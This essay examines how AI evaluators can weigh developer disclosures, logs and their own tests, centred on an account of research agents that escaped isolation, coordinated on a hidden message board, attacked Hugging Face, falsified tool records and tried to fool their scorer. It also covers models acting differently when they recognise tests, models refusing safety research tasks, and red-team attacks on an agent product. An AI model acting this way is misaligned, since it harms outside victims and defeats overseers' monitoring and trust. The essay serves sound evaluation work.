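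Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers never ran the monitoring test and the other 800 did. The formula in Smith's slides then gives a cutoff of about 31. Developers with higher scores publish them, while about 247 with lower scores join the 200 untested developers in staying silent. The untested monitors would have averaged 50 and the hidden scores average about 15, so the silent group of about 447 averages 31. A developer with a score of 31 therefore does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

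The developer's silence still lowers the evaluator's estimate from 50 to 31. But an evaluator who assumed the worst would treat all 447 monitors as useless, greatly underestimating the 200 untested ones and, to a lesser degree, most of the others.

The evaluator can reduce withholding by finding out whether the result exists. If only 5% of developers hadn't run the test, the cutoff would fall to about 18 and fewer bad scores would stay hidden. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds the same tendency in a model where firms withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether the firm has information. An evaluator could ask for an attestation listing every test the developer has run, or agree with the developer before testing starts on which results it will receive. But it shouldn't always accept "we never ran that test" as an innocent answer, because that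 would give developers a reason to skip tests that might go badly.

Disclosure can also be harmful. In another model in Smith's slides, a firm publishes only if the benefit exceeds a fixed cost. If publishing a monitoring score hurt a developer as much as losing ten points, developers scoring below 20 would stay silent even if everyone knew they had run the test. Detailed results might help a competitor, or help someone build a weapon. These risks are a fair reason not to publish the results, but a weaker reason to withhold them from an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

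These theories are probably too cynical about some companies. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the theories can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. Anthropic's decision to publish its models' break-ins may be an example. In the stock-market model in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023), public information can also lead managers to disclose more, contrary to common intuition. If AI developers respond in the same way, an evaluator that publishes its own results may lead them to disclose more.

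### Claims that nobody can check

The seller in Grossman's model could hide the number of apples but couldn't lie about it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for the opposite case, in which a speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two cases as the ends of a continuum. Developers' statements fall all along that continuum. A transcript that an evaluator can compare with other records is close to the verifiable end, while the statement "we consider the risk to be low" is close to cheap talk.

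*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis of cheap talk, shows that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a model's true safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the developer wants the evaluator's estimate to be ten points higher than the truth. If the evaluator believed exact numbers, the developer would add ten to each. The evaluator would learn to subtract ten, the developer would then add more, and exact numbers would soon be useless.

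A vaguer report can still be informative. Suppose the developer wants the evaluator's estimate to be ten points above the true score, and reports "poor" for scores below 30 and "good" for the rest. The evaluator then estimates 15 after "poor" and 65 after "good", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true score is 20, the developer would like an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it does best by reporting "poor". If the true score is exactly 30, it would like an estimate of 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. With this ten-point bias, the developer would sometimes misreport if there were more than two categories. With a bias of 25 points or more, the evaluator could learn nothing from the report.

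How much an evaluator can learn from unsupported talk therefore depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but it reveals nothing if their interests are exactly opposed. A developer and an evaluator both want to know why a test crashed, so an engineer's spoken explanation may be quite reliable. Their interests are further apart on whether the model is safe enough to release next week. But developers caught lying may face legal penalties or lose access to a good evaluator, so their statements usually deserve more weight than pure cheap talk.

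### When the developer shows only its best results

A developer may share genuine results but choose which ones to share. Milgrom considered a seller whose buyer has time for only a few pieces of evidence. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) showed in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a hand-picked sample can be more useful to an evaluator than a random sample of the same size, provided the evaluator knows how many results the developer chose from.

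Suppose a model's score on a safety test varies randomly between runs, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single random run will typically be off by about 5 points. The best of ten runs will be about 7.7 points too high on average, but the evaluator can subtract 7.7. The corrected score is more accurate than a single random run, with a typical error of only about 2.9 points, because extreme luck is rare on a bell curve and the best scores from different sets of ten runs tend to be close together. The average of all ten runs would be better still, with a typical error of about 1.6 points.

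Roughly, selection helps the evaluator only if large strokes of luck are rare enough. If luck followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the best of ten runs would vary by about 6.2 points, more than one random run would. The exact condition depends on F(x), the probability that luck adds no more than x points. Picking from a larger set helps the evaluator if log(−log F(x)) is concave in x, and does harm if it is convex.

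An evaluator often doesn't know how many runs the developer made. The best of 100 runs is about 12.5 points too high on average, so an evaluator who assumes ten runs when there were 100 will overestimate the score by nearly 5 points. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that uncertainty about the number of results tends to hurt the evaluator, though a selected sample can still be better for the evaluator than a random one. They also found that selection can help even an evaluator who doesn't suspect it, if that evaluator was strongly inclined to reject the claim anyway. An evaluator of AI systems shouldn't count on that, since it's easy to ask how many runs there were.

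These results are about scores that vary by degree. They give little reassurance to an evaluator looking for a rare failure, because a developer with 100,000 transcripts can easily find ten that don't show it.

### Should the developer's word replace the evaluator's own reasons?

An evaluator who uses Bayes' rule combines the developer's report with what they already know. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat someone who knows better. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. She adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her argument applies when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves.

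A developer's better track record is a good reason to give its report more weight. Suppose a developer answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about its model correctly, an evaluator answers 70% correctly, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the developer will be right about 79% of the time. An evaluator who overrules the developer whenever its own reasons feel strong will probably do worse than one who never overrules it, since people tend to overrate their own reasons.

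Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside their own reasons have no way to tell when an authority has gone badly wrong. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions a person weighs along with other evidence. Christoph Jäger objects that somebody with good reasons for a belief shouldn't have to drop them when an authority agrees. He also thinks a good authority should help people understand a subject as well as tell them what is true.

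In the track-record example, both evaluators should side with the developer when their results differ from its result. But an evaluator that combines its own result with the developer's will be about 79% confident when the two disagree and 95% confident when they agree. An evaluator that replaces its own result with the developer's will be 90% confident in both cases, which is too high when the results disagree and too low when they agree.

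A direct contradiction is a harder case. Suppose the developer reports that its model never switches off its monitor, but the model does so in the evaluator's test. Using the earlier numbers, the probability of that result is 0.7 if the behaviour exists and 0.02 if it doesn't. The result alone would raise the estimate from 20% to about 90%, and the developer's clean report would lower it to about 85%. If the evaluator accepted the developer's word in place of its own evidence, it would conclude that the behaviour didn't exist despite having a transcript of it.

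Zagzebski could reply that the developer isn't an authority on this question, either because it has a stake in the answer or because the transcript shows that it got the answer wrong. The first reason is reasonable, and would rule out replacement for many of a developer's claims about safety. If she gave the second, she would concede most of Lackey's point, since the evaluator would have to use its own evidence to decide whether to trust the developer.

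Now suppose the developer reports the behaviour but the evaluator's test comes out clean. Adding the two pieces of evidence gives an estimate of about 38%, while under replacement the evaluator believes the developer. If the developer supplies a convincing transcript, replacement gives the right answer, because a clean test doesn't change what the model did elsewhere. Adding the evidence also gives that answer if the evaluator weights the transcript properly.

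Addition seems the better rule for an evaluator that can judge roughly how good each piece of evidence is. Replacement is safer when the evaluator can't judge that, or when its own reasons came from the developer in the first place. For example, if an evaluator blames a failure on a faulty tool only because one of the developer's engineers did, it shouldn't count that belief as support for the same explanation in the developer's report.

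## How far can logs and summaries replace watching the system run?

An evaluator who has a transcript of a model switching off its monitor has good reason to reject a developer's claim that the model never does so. But evaluators usually read transcripts weeks after the event, and usually get them from the developer. Logs can replace watching the system run only if they are complete, genuine and read correctly. METR and Redwood Research faced all these problems in August 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

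### Four ways a log can mislead

Selected logs mislead an evaluator when they differ from the logs left out. A developer may hold back the worst runs, but an honest search can also miss them. If an engineer collects every transcript that mentions a stolen password, the set will leave out transcripts from agents that helped plan the theft but never mentioned the password. The evaluator can ask for the exact search rule, and for a set chosen by a rule simple enough to run again. It can also sample random events from a separate record and check how many come from runs it has received.

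A log has gaps if the software never recorded some events or lost the records later. For example, a run may continue after the recording stops, or a machine may restart and wipe the last hour of the log. The remaining log can look normal. To find gaps, an evaluator needs to compare the log with a second record of the same activity, such as network traffic.

Logs could be altered even if the developer is honest, because a capable model may be able to change the records of its own work. The best check is to compare them with a copy that neither the model nor the developer could access. A developer can also calculate a digital fingerprint for each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and give the codes to the evaluator straight away. The codes won't reveal changes made before they were calculated.

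Evaluators can misread a log even when it is complete and genuine. For example, a careless reader might have believed Claude Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning about being in a simulation. To catch such errors, two people can read the same random sample separately and compare notes. If an AI model does the reading, evaluators can test it by including transcripts whose contents they already know.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

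In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages in the system they installed software from. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11.

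OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20, partly because Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI's staff had just found.

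OpenAI therefore could not give a first-hand account of the attack. Its staff had to reconstruct the events from logs, as the outside investigators did later. The staff knew the systems far better than the investigators did, but their advantage in working out what the agents had done that week was mostly that OpenAI held the records.

### What the investigators could and couldn't do

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August.

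They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to hide their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

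OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to the software system on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. Those dates excluded the agents' earlier message boards, which went back to May, and their breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19. The agreement also ruled out questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company planned to fix them.

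The investigators could not query the main model, a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented experiments that logs can't replace. With access to the model, the investigators could have recreated the moment when an agent joined the attack, changed one detail, such as making its task solvable, and checked whether the agent still joined.

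They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves either, so they had to ask for each set of data. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. For the analysis, they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the terms. The investigators opened the report by stating that OpenAI had made no important cuts that the text didn't mention. Such a statement is useful because readers learn whether the investigators thought the missing details mattered, but it doesn't let readers check the reasoning. For example, the investigators calculated that machine restarts had wiped 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board, but put the true figure at 3–4%. OpenAI removed their reasons for the lower figure.

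### How 80 transcripts became 1,300

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day.

OpenAI had found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This was a reasonable way to find agents that had attacked Hugging Face, but less suited to showing how many had taken part or what else they had been doing. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. They sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but were willing to publish with what they had if they could explain what was missing. OpenAI chose to have them publish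 with the existing data because collecting everything would take much longer.

During the second visit, the investigators measured how much their transcripts were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to their transcripts. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six, which in so small a sample is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 64%. OpenAI then took 2,000 messages, of which about 300 clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches the search had missed, the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

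So OpenAI's original selection had left out about 70% of what the investigators wanted to study. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this, and it confirmed the problem using a much larger sample than the investigators had. It then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for the message board's address. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, they had about 1,300 transcripts.

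The new transcripts changed the investigators' account a good deal. After the second visit, they still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. Once they had transcripts from nearly all the message authors, they could see who had written and read each message, and follow projects that involved hundreds of agents. They had thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of these projects, but it was part of an agent's name, usually an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also learned that the agents had falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, Cotra said that the team didn't understand the agents' complex organisation until its last day at OpenAI.

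Reading the 285 transcripts more carefully probably wouldn't have revealed most of this. The investigators needed to know what was missing, and they found out by comparing the transcripts with the message board.

### Tracing a hundred messages

The investigators repeated the check on the larger set. They drew 100 random messages posted between July 7 and 13, leaving out files, and had an AI model search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. It identified the likely author of another six but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart had wiped that part of it. It found no author for the remaining message.

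The 99 messages with a known author suggest that the set included nearly all the right agents, so selection was no longer a serious problem. But only 93 messages had a known action, which suggests that the transcripts of those agents still had gaps. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

A sample of 100 leaves some doubt about figures like these. Suppose an evaluator traces 90 of 100 messages. If p is the share it traced, n is the size of the sample and z is 1.96, a common formula for a 95% interval is:

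(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 83% to 94%. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true share. Tracing 900 of 1,000 messages would narrow the range to about 88% to 92%.

For the investigators' own results, the formula gives about 86% to 97% for the exact actions and 95% to nearly 100% for authorship. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is the most likely reading, but 100 messages are not quite enough to establish it.

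The check also counted messages rather than agents. The board held about 63,000 messages besides the files, roughly 50 per agent. An agent that posted only once had less than a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in the sample, so dozens of quiet agents could have been missing with little effect on the result.

A more serious limit is that both records depended on the same message board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, and the investigators took the messages from the board. The check could not reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The investigators found agents sharing files elsewhere, and their searches of the transcripts suggested that this was a small part of the total, but most of those transcripts belonged to agents that had used the board.

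The agents might also have altered the board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators found attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much. They had no transcripts from the final days before the copy, so they couldn't rule out bigger changes. The transcripts do match one outside record, Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents' access on July 13.

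### When an AI model reads the logs

The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

They therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, sorted the messages by topic and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could, but they acknowledge that they often had to defer to the agents.

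Some of the errors the investigators caught were careless. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified records. A later search specifically for them found 96 affected transcripts but still missed several cases.

The results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. With a narrow definition, the AI readers found that at least 20% of the agents had clearly shown interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser definitions had found about 50%. Someone who read only the finished summary might not realise how much the definition had affected the number.

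Other errors tended to favour the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a temporary test. The AI reader that described the incident didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk told The New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

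GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had carried out the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Its summaries are weak evidence partly because models from the same company may have learned to see the same behavior as normal, so an AI reader might overlook misconduct it considers acceptable. It might also lie. The investigators found no example of this, but copies of the same model had worked with other agents on things they knew were forbidden, and the investigators weren't confident they would have detected a lie.

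If an AI model that summarizes logs tends to describe deception as ordinary teamwork, its summaries will show little deception however much there was. Having another copy of the model check the logs won't help much, since it will probably make the same mistake.

An AI reader is much easier to check when it reports finding something. In one search for agents that had thought about warning a human, the AI reader flagged ten cases, and closer inspection confirmed between three and six of them. Nobody can do the same for the cases it failed to flag. The investigators' claim that many agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer is well supported because they could quote the agents' own reasoning. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker because it rests largely on AI readers having found few examples. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers,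 but its reviews covered millions of runs, so it presumably relied on AI models too.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators built a program, with help from AI agents, to estimate when each action happened. They tested it on about 139,000 actions whose times they already knew, hiding each time and comparing it with the program's estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, but the worst was about nine hours off. For 20 other actions, they asked OpenAI for the true times, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

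The investigators had no comparable list of correct answers for deception. They could have made a short one by reading some transcripts closely themselves or by planting examples, though planted examples are often easier to spot than real ones. A model from another company would probably have had different blind spots, but OpenAI might not have allowed its use, since it was unwilling to publish more than thirty direct quotations from its agents' reasoning.

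Despite these problems, using AI readers was a reasonable choice. Without them, the investigators could have read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and would have had to rely on OpenAI's staff to tell them which ones mattered.

### OpenAI's report on the same events

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI had used some of the investigators' work, but they hadn't seen its report in advance, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims. The two accounts match on the main sequence of events and on which models took part, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both depend largely on OpenAI's logs.

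OpenAI covered a longer period, from May to July 19, in less detail. It disclosed that on June 27 a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made those missed warnings its main story. OpenAI's account of them is fairly believable, since it had little reason to invent them.

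OpenAI could also study how the behaviour had developed, which the investigators' agreement didn't cover. It reviewed old training runs and found that the main model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. This is probably the most useful published information about the cause of the attack, and an outsider would have needed the training records to discover it.

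Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report also left out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the examples of their messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's account of the break-in was slightly shorter, but it included lines of code and evidence from its own systems.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators hadn't had time to check these labels carefully. The order of events is better evidence for Wijk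 and colleagues' view. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face more than two days later.

This disagreement affects what OpenAI should fix. Hiding the solutions better would remove the reason for the attack if the agents were looking for them, but would do little if the agents already had them and were trying to fool the scorer.

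The reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents' tampering worked. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found falsified records in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all were small tests and easy to spot. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one in the transcripts. OpenAI may also have meant only that the agents never changed earlier entries, and the investigators found no successful case of that either. OpenAI reviewed the investigators' drafts before publication, so it could have explained the difference.

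### Were the terms good enough?

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important one. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure would show more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Readers have only OpenAI's account of that break-in.

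Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the secrecy. She said outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though the companies that build them also want to protect their intellectual property. Her comparison seems a good answer to OpenAI's refusal to let the investigators publish certain details, but a weaker one to the limits on what they could see. The investigators had already read more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and the larger restriction was on which events they could study.

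An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said OpenAI would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. This reply doesn't explain why the agreement stopped at July 13. The narrow scope may have helped the investigators publish within a month, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. Some developers have since promised certain evaluators broader access.

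The investigators were more positive than the critics, calling the exercise an excellent precedent and praising OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked. Some of this praise warrants caution because METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They disclosed that these concerns affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stood by their main conclusions. Even so, they are less confident that they understand this attack than they are about simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand.

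## What do an evaluator's own tests show, and what do they miss?

The investigators at OpenAI could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't run the model again with one detail changed. An evaluator that can run a model chooses the question, controls the conditions and repeats the run as often as its budget allows. It can also test for behaviour the developer never thought to look for or record.

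In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it kept working and built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

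This account comes from OpenAI, and the quick repair makes the company look good, but OpenAI had little reason to invent the flaws. If CAISI had only analysed the design, it might have stopped at its first, mistaken conclusion. Its working attack showed that the flaws mattered, so nobody had to take CAISI's word for it.

The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse that year. Its testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This made weaknesses easier to find, but the results don't show how often an outsider would succeed. OpenAI made a similar point in December 2026 about AI agents that search its models for misbehaviour. Their findings depend on the agents' access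 and resources, and don't show how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use.

A direct test is therefore at its best when it shows that something can happen. A failed attack is much harder to interpret.

### Why a test may find nothing

An evaluator's tests may miss a weakness because the evaluator didn't try hard enough or used the wrong methods. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. But when CAISI tried attacks developed specifically for the new version, the success rate rose dramatically. An evaluator that used only the older attacks would have seen the improvement and missed the remaining weakness.

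Elicitation, getting a model to show the most it can do, also takes money. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills, which OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound. That seems right, since someone with more money could presumably get better performance from the model.

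The evaluator may also have tested a different system from the one the public uses. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and one of the four was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Findings about a snapshot may not hold for the finished model. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research tasks. A refusal may be a problem in itself, but it doesn't show whether the model would have done the work honestly.

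Asking for the released version doesn't always help evaluators, because its safeguards can hide how dangerous the model could be. But to test the safeguards themselves, evaluators need the same ones that users will face.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can also distort a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise a test. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical task or measured the model's performance. A transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model classed it as a test.

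The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

These figures measure how well models can identify a test when asked. A model that can do this may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks, and may not act on the answer. The researchers also didn't test whether the models hid what they recognised.

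To find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, researchers can alter that belief and keep the task the same. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, its rate of covert actions, meaning misbehaviour it tried to hide, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would have found only about half as much covert action as o3 took when it wasn't thinking about tests. Apollo Research was arguing for more access for evaluators like itself, but the experiment is a good one because only the reasoning changed.

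A newer result suggests the same thing, though its author calls it very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

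Tests can make a model look worse than it is in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex runs.

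The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they interpreted the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The result also serves OpenAI's interests. Still, this is plausibly a case where a developer's logs of ordinary use are better evidence than a test.

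Bad behaviour in a test that the model recognises as a test is ambiguous for another reason. Li and colleagues note that the model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes it is being tested, but they will miss some. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Declining was probably more useful to readers than reporting a clean result the evaluator didn't believe.

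### What 200 runs can and can't show

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 200 times and never sees it use a password without permission. If the model does this at a rate p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^200. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, the evaluator solves:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives almost the same answer because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

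Suppose the developer has examined 10,000 sessions and found 20 cases, a rate of 0.2%. The evaluator's clean result doesn't contradict this, because at that rate 200 runs have a 67% chance of containing no cases. The evaluator would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose instead that the evaluator sees one case. Its own estimate is then 0.5%, more than double the developer's, but the difference means very little, because 33% of such tests would find at least one case at the developer's rate. At that rate, 6% would find at least two cases and 0.8% at least three. Only 0.08%, or about one test in 1,300, would find four or more, so four cases would need an explanation.

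The developer's figure is also uncertain, but not enough to remove the conflict. Twenty cases in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.31%. Even at that rate, the chance of four or more cases in 200 is only about 0.4%.

This may not be a real discovery, because an evaluator that tests many behaviours will get some surprising results by chance. For example, if it tests 100 behaviours, each with a true rate of 0.2%, it has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one of them four or more times.

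The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and they may not be. An evaluator might reach 200 runs by running 10 tasks 20 times each. If all four cases came from one task, the evaluator has learned something about that task but little about the overall rate. A result with no cases has the same weakness, because an evaluator who randomly chooses only 10 tasks could miss a kind of task that makes up as much as a quarter of ordinary use.

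A test of 200 runs is good at finding common problems: the chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs is about one in 28,000. But a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would happen ten times a day in a product with a million daily sessions, and an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs to be reasonably sure of seeing it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has published work on predicting rare failures from 30 times fewer runs. For now, the developer's records will usually be better evidence about very rare behaviour, if somebody has searched them properly.

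### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A developer's and an evaluator's results can also differ by far more than chance would explain, even if neither has made a mistake. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses and got scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. It published both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model launched in September 2026.

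The 62.7% result came from the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% result came from the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

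Each figure is the best score across six levels of reasoning effort, and the best level was different for each harness. At the maximum level, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Memory evidently mattered more than effort, because the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest level.

OpenAI had already investigated a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score of 7.8% puzzled its staff (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When they looked at its attempts, they saw the model spending a long time on each move and making little progress. The harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and the score on the public games rose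 from 13.3% to 38.3%.

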